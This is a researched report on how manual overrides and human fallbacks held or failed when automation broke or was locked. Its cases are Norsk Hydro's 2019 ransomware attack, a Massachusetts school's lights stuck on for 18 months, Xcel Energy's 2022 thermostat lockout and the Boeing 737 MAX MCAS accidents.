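On 19 March 2019, ransomware (malicious software that encrypts files so that attackers can demand payment) disabled computers across Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer with about 35,000 employees. The company shut down its whole network.

The effect on production varied widely. Norsk Hydro's *Hydro subject to cyber attack* (2019), issued the same day, reported normal production in energy and in bauxite and alumina, the raw materials for aluminium. Its Norwegian smelters and its remelting plants also ran normally, but with more manual work. In rolling and extrusion, several plants stopped because they could not connect to their production systems. Extrusion plants push hot aluminium through a shaped steel die to make parts such as window frames.

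Rolling was back to normal output within about a week, again with more manual work, but extrusion took longer. The figures below come from Argus' *Hydro extruding still hobbled by cyber attacks* (2019), Norsk Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 26* (2019), and the company's updates of 27 and 28 March.

| Date | Extrusion and tubing | Building Systems (facades, windows and doors) |
|---|---|---|
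| 21 March | About half of capacity for extrusion as a whole | No separate figure |
| 26 March | 70 to 80 percent | Almost at a standstill |
| 27 March | Approaching normal | About 20 percent |
| 28 March | 80 to 85 percent | 40 to 50 percent |

These figures come from the company, which was trying to reassure customers and investors when it published them. But it also published unfavorable figures, including a business unit at a standstill.

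### What "manual" meant at Hydro

Much of the manual work at Norsk Hydro was paperwork. Two Hydro executives explained in the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons* that most factories could keep going because production was not directly connected to the company's shared IT platform. But the factories had no customer lists or order books, so they could not keep going for long.

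At Hydro's largest American plant, in Cressona, Pennsylvania, the furnaces could still melt aluminium, but nobody knew what to make. BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom* reports that Hydro has more than 50,000 dies and uses software to tell workers which one to take off the shelf. Staff phoned customers to ask them to resend their orders, printed the orders using old computers from storage, and had salespeople in safety gear carry the sheets to the machines.

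Plants with paper copies did much better. At Lichtervelde in Belgium, a sales manager who distrusted the IT system printed all the orders every Monday and put them in a ring binder. The attack came on a Monday night, and the plant carried on almost as usual. In Hamburg, staff had printed a list of their 16,000 spare parts months earlier, according to Norsk Hydro's *Employees find creative solutions in response to cyber-attack*.

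Some machines did need manual control, but Hydro had lost both the controls and the skill. Halvor Molland, its head of communications, told the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority that these machines were so automated that no current employee had ever run them by hand. Retired employees came back and offered to help. Molland also said the company had removed "a few too many buttons" and learned that it made sense to put some manual controls back. Companies rarely admit this in public, and Molland had no obvious reason to exaggerate it.

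The retirees' contribution is harder to judge. Briggs (2019), in *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency*, writes that they knew the old paper system. At the plant in Magnor, according to BloombergQuint, they helped print and sort orders. Molland did not go as far as headlines saying that pensioners had saved Hydro. None of these accounts gives the number of retirees or of the machines they ran. A fallback that relies on retired workers gets weaker every year, and Hydro had no guarantee that any of them would volunteer.

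Elsewhere, staff replaced the lost software with other software. The IT team in Tønder, Denmark, bought a server and 25 PCs and quickly wrote a new system for four tubing plants. Magnor lost the program that ran its production line and got a copy on a flash drive from a similar Danish plant. The copy worked well enough, though all its text was in Danish.

### How long it lasted and what it cost

Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) states that all 35,000 employees worked manually for about three weeks. They can't all have run machinery by hand, since Hydro's energy and alumina businesses reported normal production throughout. Molland says most of the group had to manage without its computers for six to eight weeks. Full recovery took more than a year, according to Idaho National Laboratory.

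Hydro put the cost of the first week at 300 to 350 million Norwegian kroner, mostly from lost margins and volumes in extrusion. Norsk Hydro's *Fourth quarter 2019 firm response in weak markets* estimates 650 to 750 million for the whole year, so almost half the loss came in the first week, when output was lowest. The later account by the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority gives more than 800 million. Hydro did not publish a separate figure for manual operation, but the losses would presumably have been larger if its plants had not been able to run manually.

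| Condition | Ukraine, 2015 | Norsk Hydro, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Crews switched substations to manual the same afternoon. | Staff shut down the network overnight, following a set procedure according to BloombergQuint. |
| Control path | Failed in the control room, worked at the substations. | Good at most plants. Some machines had lost their manual controls. |
| Awareness | Dispatchers lost their displays, so crews had to look for themselves. | Workers could see the machines but not the orders. |
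| Time | The outage had already happened, and mild weather made a few hours bearable. | Days, partly because Hydro could deliver from stock. |
| Skill | Strong, from dealing with ordinary faults. | Patchy. Nobody still employed had run some of the machines by hand. |
| Bearable cost | Months of constrained operation. | 650 to 750 million kroner for the whole attack. |

### The American "retro" law and what came of it

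In 2015, Michael Assante of SANS and two colleagues argued for adding people and non-programmable backup controls to the most vital parts of the American grid. E&E News reports that one of them recalled a man called Fred, who used to sleep at his substation and changed settings when told to.

Several senators proposed a two-year Department of Energy pilot programme to study analogue, non-digital and physical systems for the grid, which they called a "retro" approach, according to Route Fifty's *Plan to Dumb-Down the Power Grid In Name of Cybersecurity Passes Senate* (2018). The sponsors of the bill, the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act, told Power Magazine that with manual procedures in place, an attacker would have to physically touch the equipment.

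Congress enacted the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act in December 2019 as part of the annual defence bill. The Senate version authorised $11.5 million, left participation voluntary and gave regulators no new powers. The Department of Energy's web page *Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force* lists the work that followed: a strategy for building cybersecurity into engineering design, a searchable collection of more than 75 standards, reference designs for control systems and 20 categories of vulnerability. These may well be useful, but the department's descriptions do not mention a trial of manual backups. The page still lists the final report as "coming soon".

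Official advice has since become more direct. In May 2025, CISA issued a list of five measures with the FBI, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy, and the last was to practise manual operation. The other four are meant to keep attackers out, so manual operation is for when those fail.

In May 2026 CISA went further with CI Fortify, an initiative that asks operators of critical infrastructure to plan for running cut off from outside networks for weeks or months, and to rehearse a move to manual operation in case isolation fails, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*. Isolation comes first because it lets local automation keep running. Hydro's hydropower plants had been isolated in a similar way in 2019, because Norwegian rules required them to keep their systems separate from the company's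 IT platform, and the attack did not reach them. CI Fortify is not binding, but the law firm Crowell & Moring expects regulators, insurers and courts to refer to it after an incident (*CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, 2026).

American utilities have a programme nicknamed the "MacGyver Project", after a television hero known for improvising. Kauffman's *The 'MacGyver Project'* describes plans to run the grid without its digital systems, partly by keeping "pistol grip handles", the mechanical switches that open and close circuits at a substation.

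Nobody seems to have published a count of the utilities that have kept such handles, or of those whose crews practise with them. The closest thing to one is a January 2016 review by FERC and NERC of nine unnamed American utilities. E&E News reports that all nine had detailed plans for recovering from a widespread blackout, and that the review had 102 pages of suggested improvements. Having a plan doesn't show that crews have practised it, and nine utilities that agreed to take part are weak evidence about the rest.

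### The cost and safety of keeping manual operation

Marty Edwards, who then led the US government's response team for attacks on industrial control systems, told E&E News that manual operation is easier for a company with its staff in one small region than for one spread over several states. A crew that had to visit five substations and spend half an hour at each would finish in five hours if each drive took half an hour, but would need twelve and a half hours if each drive took two.

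Others think the money would do more good elsewhere. Cris Thomas, a security specialist, called pursuing manual operation at the expense of cyberdefence "a step backward" and preferred better patches and more secure code. The head of Siemens USA, which sells smart-grid equipment, argued that a smarter grid prevents blackouts. On ordinary days, automation does restore power faster than a crew in a truck. But Hydro lost its network despite having antivirus software, outside testers and a cyber insurance policy.

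The safety objection is stronger. SANS praised the Ukrainian crews but noted that running a grid without central dispatch carries risks. A crew closing a breaker by hand may not know whether the line beyond it is damaged or whether colleagues are working on it, unless someone is keeping track by radio. Briggs quotes Molland's concern that heavy machinery could seriously injure people if it lost power in an uncontrolled way. Someone who has never run a machine by hand is also more likely to get hurt doing so in an emergency. These risks are a good reason to train people, or to decide in advance to shut a process down safely and leave it off, rather than to keep a manual switch that nobody practises using.

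The cost of a manual fallback depends heavily on what a company tries to keep. Keeping an existing handle on a breaker costs little, and printing the order book every week costs almost nothing. Keeping a full crew that can run a plant by hand for months costs much more, as does practice that disrupts normal running, such as Britain's telephone dispatch during planned outages. A rough upper limit on yearly spending is the yearly chance of losing the software multiplied by the loss that the fallback would prevent. If Hydro expected an attack like the one in 2019 once every 20 years, and manual controls would save it 200 million kroner each time, the controls would be worth up to 10 million kroner a year. This estimate leaves out injuries and harm to customers, which matter more for a grid than for a maker of window frames.

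## Building controls that could not be overridden: school lights and home thermostats

Light switches and thermostats are the manual controls most people use every day, but in many newer buildings they depend on software, which can leave people unable to use them. A high school in Massachusetts could not turn off its lights normally for 18 months because nobody had made sure that staff could turn them off without the software. In Colorado, an electricity company deliberately stopped about 22,000 households from changing their thermostats for hours on a hot day.

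### From a wired switch to a request

An ordinary light switch interrupts the current to the lamp. In a networked lighting system, the lamp usually has power all the time, and a device in the fitting sets its brightness based on the messages it receives. Pressing a wall button only sends a request to a controller or server. The software combines the request with a timetable and readings from light and motion sensors, then sends the lamp a command. This saves energy because the software can dim the lights when the sun comes out. But the button may do nothing if the server fails, unless someone has installed a second route to the lamps.

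Designers also have to decide what the lamps do when the server fails. A school has good reason to choose "on", since a failure during a fire could otherwise leave children in the dark. The lamps then stay on until the software recovers or someone cuts their power.

A smart thermostat still switches the air conditioner on and off itself, but people outside the home can now change its target temperature. Under Google's terms for its Nest thermostats, a utility notifies Google when demand is high, and Google's servers then change the setting. Customers can override this by turning the thermostat to another temperature.

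*Beyond Automation*, by Bourg, Godinez and colleagues, describes tests of two thermostat brands in 63 Californian homes. One brand lets the company running a programme add a "block override" setting to its commands. The researchers left it off, so participants could always override. If a company turns it on, customers still have a thermostat on the wall but can't use it to change the temperature.

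### How Minnechaug's lights stayed on

Minnechaug Regional High School, in Wilbraham, got a new building in 2012 with an automated lighting system made by Fifth Light Technology. The system dimmed the lights when there was enough daylight, which saved the district about $2,000 a month, according to Kennedy (2023), in *Lighting snafu at high school has cost Massachusetts district at least $100,000*.

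In August 2021, malware corrupted the server and the lights defaulted to on. The school had no override switch, no administrator access to the server and no backup software to restore it, according to the Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General's *Mitigating Risks from Smart Technology in School Buildings* (2023). Any of these might have shortened the failure considerably, and with a switch, staff could have turned the lights off the same evening.

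In a letter to the town's selectmen, the district's assistant superintendent, Osborne (2022), described what the district tried, and a memo he wrote in January 2023 continues the story:

1. The district looked for the original installer. The company had changed hands several times, and it took weeks to find anyone who knew the system. The new owner estimated that a complete replacement would cost more than $1.2 million and have to wait for a summer.
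2. A software consultant tried to find a way to patch the system or add a simple timer or on/off switch, but this proved impossible.
3. Engineers working with the new owner proposed replacing only the server, the control boards and some other hardware. The district had ordered the parts by November 2021.
4. The server arrived by March 2022, but suppliers repeatedly delayed the other parts, which the school finally received that October.
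5. The vendor was due to switch over the software during the December break, but postponed the work on the last day of school before it.

The vendor finished in February 2023. The switchover took three working days, so nearly all of the 18 months was spent finding the right people and waiting for them and their parts.

### Removing bulbs and cutting breakers

Staff could still turn off some of the lights. They shut off breakers for exterior lights every day and took many bulbs and fixtures out of classrooms. The school had nearly 7,000 lights, according to WBUR's *There is a light that never goes out in a Wilbraham school*. If removing a bulb takes two minutes, removing all of them would take one person about 233 hours, or nearly six working weeks. The school would then have no light during the day until someone put the bulbs back.

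Cutting the breakers for the whole building would have been quicker, but Osborne told the selectmen that there was no manageable way to override the lights without taking "other essential systems offline". He did not name these systems. The Reminder's *MSBA rule changes sought after Minnechaug lighting debacle* (2023) gives another reason: if staff cut the power at night, the lights might not come back on in the morning.

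Leaving the lights on was probably the right choice. The district estimated that this added $2,000 to $5,000 a month to the electricity bill, or roughly $70 to $170 a night. To save that money, the district would have risked having to send about 1,200 students home.

Of the six conditions, the control path failed first, because the only normal route to the lights ran through the broken server. The other routes were too costly. Staff had permission to turn off the lights, could see that they were on and had time to act, since there was no immediate danger. Turning off a light takes no special skill, but nobody at the school could repair the server. Minnechaug's lights stayed at one setting, a much cruder fallback than in Google's data-centre cooling, where on-site rules keep adjusting the plant after the AI stops.

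### Dependence on one vendor

In his January 2023 memo, Osborne wrote that the district could not hire someone else after the vendor postponed the work because the system was proprietary and "no other vendor can complete this work". That left the district with little bargaining power. Osborne wrote that the district would pursue any recourse it could, but would avoid anything that might delay the repair. A school committee member suggested charging the vendor for the extra electricity, according to The Reminder's *Utilities and need for substitutes put financial pressure on HWRSD* (2023). The Inspector General's office later decided not to try to recover money for the district.

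An override that depends on a vendor can weaken even if nobody touches the equipment. Minnechaug's lights worked for about nine years, but in that time Fifth Light was sold, its new owners lost track of the people who understood the product, and the system became too old to keep supporting. School buildings last for decades, so their owners should expect to need repairs after the original vendor has gone.

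The Inspector General asked the state's school building authority to consider having schools use open-source software where possible and accept proprietary software only with a written plan for its maintenance and end of life. The district would keep administrator control. Plans for failures could include a manual override and training staff to run the system without the vendor.

These are sensible ideas, but I think the emphasis on open source is slightly misplaced. Open-source software might have let the district hire another contractor, but it would not have added a manual switch. The superintendent told Fox News that others should buy systems more than one vendor can service, which addresses the dependence on a single vendor more directly. A hard-wired switch that could turn off the lights without the server would have helped even if no vendor was available.

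### Where the accounts differ

The Inspector General and the Press Herald reported malware, but some press accounts give a vaguer cause. WBUR called the failure a computer glitch, and CE Pro's *When Building Automation Systems Go Awry* (2023) called it a software glitch. In August 2022 Osborne had written only that the system failed.

The official documents disagree about who owned the product. The Inspector General wrote that Cooper Industries bought Fifth Light and that Reflex Lighting was a vendor for Cooper. Osborne's memo calls Reflex the "new final owner", and WBUR also describes it as the owner. This confusion probably helps explain why the district struggled to find someone to make the repair.

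Accounts also differ on what the cost covers. The Inspector General's figure of up to $150,000 includes both extra electricity and repairs, while The Reminder attributes the whole amount to electricity. Kennedy's figures support the Inspector General's account. They put the extra electricity at $36,000 to $90,000 over 18 months and repairs at about $60,000, for a total of $96,000 to $150,000. If the system had saved $2,000 a month for ten years, as the district said, the cost of the failure equaled 40 to 63 percent of those savings.

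The most important difference between the accounts is how they describe the repair. According to Kennedy, the superintendent said that the new system included a manual override, but according to WBUR, the president of Reflex promised a "remote override switch". A wall switch that cuts the current would work with the server down, whereas a remote switch might depend on the same network or server as the rest of the system. Neither account explains how the new switch works or whether anyone has tried it with the server off.

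### Xcel's thermostat lockout

Xcel Energy's AC Rewards programme pays customers in Colorado to let the company adjust their thermostats on hot afternoons, when demand for electricity is high. Utilities call this demand response. In 2020 Xcel called 15 events of four or six hours and raised the temperature setting by 4°F (about 2°C) each time, according to an evaluation by the consultancy Guidehouse in Xcel Energy's *Summary of 60-Day Notice* (2022). Customers could leave an event by changing the temperature on their thermostat.

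Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* reports that 22,000 customers lost control of their thermostats for hours on Tuesday 30 August 2022. Temperatures were in the 90s Fahrenheit, air conditioners were running hard, and there had been an unexpected outage in Pueblo. Tony Talarico found the thermostat in his partner's home locked at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C). Others reported indoor temperatures as high as 88°F (31°C). Emmett Romine, an Xcel vice president, said it was the first time in the programme's six years that customers could not override the settings.

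The programme's terms allowed this. Xcel told customers on its website that they could opt out at any time, except in rare system emergencies, according to 9NEWS, a Denver television station. The company had already told South Dakota's regulator, in *Data Request No. 2-5* (Xcel Energy, 2019), that the regional grid operator could require mandatory events there, and that customers would not be able to opt out of them.

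Romine defended the programme by saying that customers had chosen to join and had agreed to give up some control in return for a $100 credit and $25 a year. He said it also helped everyone by making the grid more reliable. The reliability argument is strong if the alternative is a blackout, because a house at 79°F is better than one with no electricity. But the press accounts do not report how close Xcel came to cutting off customers' power.

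The consent argument is weaker, because some customers evidently did not know what they had agreed to. Talarico said he could normally override such messages and had no idea that Xcel could lock him out. A customer in Greeley told Denver7 that she thought her air conditioner was broken and paid $99 for a service call, nearly as much as the $100 sign-up credit.

Guidehouse's evaluation for Xcel Energy, finished a year before the lockout, had warned about communication and comfort. Some people did not join because they were reluctant to give up control, and Guidehouse suggested that marketing "promote customer control of devices". It also suggested that Xcel consider limiting temperatures during events, if the programme did not already do so. In April 2022 Xcel promised better communication and more analysis of temperature thresholds. If the reports of 88°F that August are right, any limit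 then in force did not keep every home reasonably cool.

### What changed after the lockout

A week later, Denver7 reported that Xcel might use such programmes more. The company kept recruiting customers for AC Rewards. Xcel Energy's *2022 Third Quarter Colorado DSM Roundtable Update* (2022) reports that more than 6,300 joined in the first nine months of 2022, including over 1,000 after Xcel began admitting Nest thermostats in the third quarter. The update covers the quarter of the lockout but does not mention it. Xcel does not seem to have announced any change to the emergency exception.

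Xcel was also studying a similar programme for gas heating, to reduce demand between 6 and 9 a.m. on the coldest days. The study had low participation and metering problems, but Xcel extended it into another winter, according to Xcel Energy's *Q3* (2022). This would be a clear case of function growth, from cooling to heating. It is unclear from the slides whether customers could opt out. A lock on heating could be more dangerous than one on cooling, depending on the weather and how far the temperature fell.

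### How often people opt out

On the best available figures, roughly one in seven participants opts out of a typical event. Bourg and colleagues cite 14.8 percent for California in the 2019 season. *Quantifying the Impact of Participant Override Behavior on a Summer Demand Response* found about 15 percent among 403 thermostats in Southern California Edison's programme that year. The two results may overlap, so they may not be independent.

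Xcel's own programme had an opt-out rate of about 20 percent in 2020, based on surveys after three events. Only 44 percent of respondents knew that an event had happened, and 44 percent of those said they had opted out. Guidehouse assumed that nobody else had. Such answers are rough at best, because when Guidehouse surveyed 83 people on a day without an event, 13 said that there had been one.

Programme rules can also keep the opt-out rate down. Bourg and colleagues note that utilities remove customers who frequently opt out. In *Data Request No. 1-22* (2019), Xcel Energy told South Dakota's regulator that it would track opt-outs and, if customers abused them, might change the terms. Under its Minnesota terms, customers who left the programme within 12 months lost their $75 sign-up credit, according to *Data Request No. 1-24* (2019).

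Still, these rates are good evidence that the override normally worked. That experience probably misled customers like Talarico, who had good reason to expect the thermostat to respond as usual, because an override that works on ordinary days may be unavailable in an emergency.

### How much the lock may have saved

Overrides make a programme less useful to the grid. *Quantifying the Impact of Participant Override Behavior* measures this with effective load carrying capability, roughly the share of a resource's nominal capacity that planners can count on when supplies are tight. Overrides reduced this share from 34 to 25 percent for the Californian programme.

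Xcel does not seem to have published how much power the lock saved, but other programs' results allow a rough estimate. Bourg and colleagues report that Californian evaluations found an average reduction of 0.54 kilowatts per home. *Smart Thermostat DR Gets a Makeover*, by Liddell, Austin and Chakraborty, reports about 0.74 kilowatts in Sacramento. At those rates, a normal event with 22,000 homes would save 12 to 16 megawatts. If 15 to 20 percent of customers usually opted out and the averages already include them, locking the thermostats would have saved another 2 to 4 megawatts.

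The true figure could be higher if many more people would have opted out that day. Bourg and colleagues found that opt-out rates stayed steady as temperatures rose, but their sample was small and they did not test emergencies. A few megawatts can matter when a grid is at its limit. Even so, most of the benefit probably came from the programme rather than the lock.

Utilities can also plan for overrides, and Utility Dive reports that prediction models now allow for some of them. If 15 percent of customers opt out, a utility must enrol about 18 percent more homes before the emergency to get the same reduction, or nearly 26,000 instead of 22,000. *Factors Affecting Override Behavior during Demand Flexibility from High-Resolution Smart Thermostat Data*, an analysis of about 5,000 households, found that temperature, housing type and a household's past overrides help predict who will override.

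How a utility runs an event can also matter. In one test by Bourg and colleagues, the software sent a new command every hour, and participants received up to seven notifications per event. No thermostat completed a full day's commands, which the researchers blamed on notification fatigue. A utility with this problem would do better to send fewer commands than to lock the thermostats.

Sacramento's utility lets the more than 30,000 participants in its programme override all events, whether it calls them for emergencies or to save money. Some participants pay an extra 50 cents per kilowatt-hour during events and slightly less at other times in summer, so overriding an event to run a 3-kilowatt air conditioner for an hour costs them an extra $1.50. These customers reduced their use by about a third more than other participants. Liddell and colleagues caution that the utility had mostly recruited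 people who were likely to benefit from the tariff, so the price may not explain the difference.

### An override lost by neglect and one withdrawn by design

| Condition | Minnechaug's lights | Xcel's lockout |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Staff were free to turn the lights off. | Xcel withdrew it for the length of the event. |
| Control path | Failed, except for breakers and bulbs. | Blocked by Xcel's command. |
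| Awareness | Anyone could see that the lights were on. | Thermostats displayed a message, but at least one customer suspected a breakdown. |
| Time | Ample. | Probably enough for most people, less for anyone vulnerable to heat. |
| Skill | None needed for a switch. Repairs needed the vendor. | None needed. |
| Bearable cost | Low for a switch, but high for the routes that remained. | Low for one household. Many overrides at once could strain the grid. |

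Nobody seems to have decided that Minnechaug should be unable to turn off its lights, so nobody was responsible for fixing the problem before the server failed. Staff could have found it during any school holiday after 2012 by disconnecting the server, with the vendor present, and trying to turn the lights off.

The same kind of test would not have revealed Xcel's lock, because the override worked during ordinary events. A customer could have learned of the exception only by reading the terms or testing the emergency mode.

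Customers and regulators could at least question Xcel's decision, and the lock lasted hours instead of months. Withdrawing an override can be reasonable when using it would harm others. But a company can easily repeat a lock, because it can send the command to thousands of homes without visiting them. Before joining, customers therefore need to know when the company may lock their thermostats, how long a lock can last and how hot their home may get.

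A deliberate lock could also become a failure like Minnechaug's if the thermostat maker's servers went down before they released it. The simplest protection is to store an end time in the thermostat, so that the lock expires without another message. Some systems may already do this, since Bourg and colleagues could send a duration with their commands to both brands.

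## How the systems gained functions: a comparison of the cases

Minnechaug's building opened without a usable manual override for its lights, and the lighting software had gained no functions before the override failed. An override in name only therefore does not prove that the software gained functions over time. The cases where it did need to be separated from the others before anyone can say how that growth happens.

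| Case | First job | Functions added | Who approved each action, before and after | Fallback | The six conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google cooling | Recommend settings | Direct control, more sites | Operators, then nobody | On-site rules | Switching to the rules: awareness doubtful, the rest probably held. Running by hand: unknown. |
| ENEOS column | Propose settings for two valves | Direct control of both | Operators, then nobody | Adjusting by hand every 15 minutes | Control path held on paper. Permission and awareness doubtful. The rest unknown. |
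| Fadhili gas plant | Control part of the gas treatment | Further parts, as planned | Not published, then nobody | Existing control system and operators | Permission and control path held on paper. The rest unknown. |
| Britain's dispatch | Batches of instructions for batteries and small units | Constraint tools, price lists, more kinds of unit, national advice | An engineer, first singly, then by the batch | Older tools, a backup system, the telephone | By telephone: permission held, time too short for hundreds of units, skill unknown. |
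| Southwest, 2011 | Protect local equipment | More schemes, one at a time | Nobody at any stage | Operators cutting off customers | Permission held. Awareness, time and skill failed. |
| Spain, 2025 | Disconnect plants at high voltage | None documented | Operators for reactors, nobody for disconnections | Operators switching reactors | Permission and skill held. Awareness and time failed. |
| Ukraine, 2015 | Switch breakers remotely | None documented | Dispatchers throughout | Crews at substations | Control path failed in the control room. All six held well enough at the substations. |
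| Norsk Hydro, 2019 | Handle orders and run machines | Undated automation of machines | Not published | Paper, telephones, retired staff | Permission and time held. Control path and skill failed on some machines. |
| Minnechaug | Dim the lights | None | Nobody at any stage | Lights on, breakers, removing bulbs | Control path failed, and the other routes cost too much. The rest held. |
| Xcel thermostats | Raise settings, with an opt-out | A lock, first used in 2022 | Xcel throughout, but customers lost their veto | None until the lock ended | Permission and control path failed. The rest mostly held. |

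### Which cases show growth

In three cases, dated public records show one system gaining functions or authority: Google's cooling, the ENEOS column and Britain's dispatch platform. In the American Southwest, the number of schemes grew, but each scheme stayed much as its owner had built it. Fadhili's agents took over more of the plant, but they did so in stages of a single project. Xcel's lock looked new to customers, although the company had described such a power to a regulator three years earlier. Spain's voltage control had too little automation.

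The cases so far show that software gains functions and that overrides fail, but they are weaker evidence that the first causes the second. Nobody has published an instance of people at Google, ENEOS or NESO needing to take over and failing. Where overrides did fail, there is mostly little or no record of how the software gained functions. The Southwest case comes closest to having both a failed override and a record of that growth.

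### Six routes, and how hard each is to reverse

Google and ENEOS stopped requiring operators to approve the software's settings, largely to save them work. Such a decision has a date and can usually be traced to a person, and engineers can technically reverse it by limiting the software to giving advice again. If they do so after some years, though, the operators might be approving settings they no longer know how to judge.

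In Britain, engineers still approve the instructions, but each press of the button now covers more of them. Engineers stopped checking them one by one without any manager having to decide that they should. Returning to individual checks would require many more engineers, or a grid with fewer and larger units.

Engineers can also widen the software's limits, as they did in the cooling trials run with Trane. This may involve changing a single number. The stop button works as before, but the software can do more damage before anyone presses it.

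When systems are joined together, by contrast, stopping one disturbs the others. The Southwest's schemes became linked through the grid, without anyone connecting their software. Data-centre companies are now deliberately linking their systems for cooling, computing jobs and power supply.

Retiring old tools is probably the hardest step to reverse, since the organisation has to buy or build them again and retrain people. It tends to come late, after the other changes have made the old tools seem unused. NESO plans to close its last old balancing systems in 2027. Hydro discovered during an attack that it had removed too many buttons.

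The authority to override a system can also move off site. Minnechaug's staff needed a vendor to turn their lights off, and Xcel's customers needed the utility to unlock their thermostats. People in this position may see the problem and know what to do, but still have to wait for someone else to act.

### MCAS: four times the authority

The Boeing 737 MAX airliner helps fill the gap in the evidence, because investigators documented both how a function grew and how the override failed. The main American account is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. It draws on an estimated 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), airlines and others, though Boeing disputes parts of it.

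In 2011 Boeing faced a more fuel-efficient rival from Airbus and decided to put larger engines on its existing 737. The engines sat further forward and higher, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To correct this, Boeing added MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System. When a sensor showed too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS acted without approval from the first design and never had an advisory stage, so its growth came from wider limits on what it could do.

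At first MCAS could act only at higher speeds, in conditions rare in airline flights, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees.

Increasing the stabiliser movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees made the safety of MCAS depend much more on a quick response from the pilot. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, gives the speed of the movement as 0.27 degrees a second. At that speed, a 0.6-degree movement ends by itself after about two seconds, and a 2.5-degree movement after just over nine. Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond within four seconds, by which time the stabiliser would have moved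 about 1.1 degrees. If the pilot took ten seconds, it would have moved the full 2.5 degrees, and MCAS could then act again.

Boeing had reason to doubt its assumption about how pilots would respond. In 2012 one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to react to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and judged the result "catastrophic". The House committee found that Boeing never gave the FAA this result. The NTSB, the American accident investigator, later noted that the pilots in the accidents had not responded as Boeing's hazard assessments assumed.

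### The review that the growth triggered

Boeing's programme leaders approved the larger MCAS on the morning of 30 March 2016. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the pilot knew.

The transport department's inspector general found that FAA staff involved in flight tests knew of the change, while certification engineers and the people approving pilot training said they did not, Courthouse News reports. Boeing told the committee that it had repeatedly disclosed MCAS and its wider range to regulators. Both accounts can be true, but Boeing had not updated some of the certification documents, and none of the 88 "issue papers" on the MAX, which the FAA uses to settle difficult points, dealt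 specifically with MCAS.

The way Boeing described MCAS also mattered. In 2013 its employees worried that calling MCAS new could mean "greater certification and training impact", and agreed to present it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, Speed Trim. This was technically accurate, but a company could describe almost any added function this way, and a reviewer who looks only for new systems will miss functions added to existing ones.

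Boeing and the FAA followed the standard process, but gaps in the FAA's guidance contributed to a serious misunderstanding of MCAS, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*. The Joint Authorities Technical Review explains how this could happen. The rules for modified aircraft covered each change and whatever the change affected. The angle sensor was an old part that MCAS did not affect, so the rules did not cover it, even though a false reading from it could activate MCAS. Nobody designed a test of how pilots would cope with MCAS either.

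In December 2015, a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single faulty sensor. After a test flight in June 2016, another wrote that "the pilot could fight the MCAS input" and end up with the stabiliser far out of position. Participants at a meeting decided that no redesign was necessary because crews could handle the problem with familiar procedures. An earlier MCAS on an Air Force tanker had used at least two sensors, acted once per activation and let pilots stop it by pulling back on the stick.

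### Why the cutout switches and the hand wheel were not enough

Two MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The crew of the first, Lion Air flight 610, had never heard of MCAS. By the time of the second crash, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, Boeing and the FAA had told airlines that crews should respond by disconnecting the stabiliser's motor with two cutout switches, then moving the stabiliser with a wheel in the cockpit.

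The times below come from Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Interim Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-8 (MAX) Registered ET-AVJ* (2020):

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:40:00 | MCAS pushes the nose down for about nine seconds. |
| 05:40:21 | MCAS acts again. The crew stop it with electric trim and partly reverse it. |
| By 05:40:43 | The crew use the cutout switches. A third activation moves nothing. |
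| 05:41:51 | The first officer tries the wheel for about five seconds and reports that it is not working. |
| About 05:43:10 | The crew restore power and make two brief nose-up corrections. |
| 05:43:21 | MCAS acts a fourth time, and the aircraft dives. |
| 05:43:44 | The recording ends. |

The switches stopped MCAS, but they also disconnected the pilots' electric trim and left the stabiliser about 2.5 units (roughly degrees) from where it needed to be. Correcting that by hand would have taken about 40 turns of the trim wheel.

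The wheel was hardest to turn just when the pilots needed it. They were pulling back on their control columns to hold the nose up, with an average force of about 94 pounds. As Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis* explains, pulling back puts more load on the tail and makes the stabiliser harder to move. So does speed, and the crew had left the engines at take-off thrust. Investigators later measured the force on a Boeing test rig:

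| Condition | Force on the wheel | Result |
|---|---|---|
| On the ground | 9 pounds | Easy |
| 250 knots, stabiliser in position | 15 | Possible with one hand |
| 340 knots, in position | 21 | Jerky and tiring |
| 340 knots, 1.5 units out | 30 to 40 | Two hands needed |
| Flight 302: about 340 knots, 2.5 units out | 42 to 53, by Boeing's calculation | The first officer could not move it |

The rig could not reproduce the last condition. In separate simulator sessions with the stabiliser set near its position on the flight, pilots could barely move the wheel at 220 knots and could not move it at all at 250 or 300. A mechanic checking the wheel on the ground would have found nothing wrong. Practice in a training simulator might also have misled pilots, because its wheel was easier to turn at 340 knots than the rig's.

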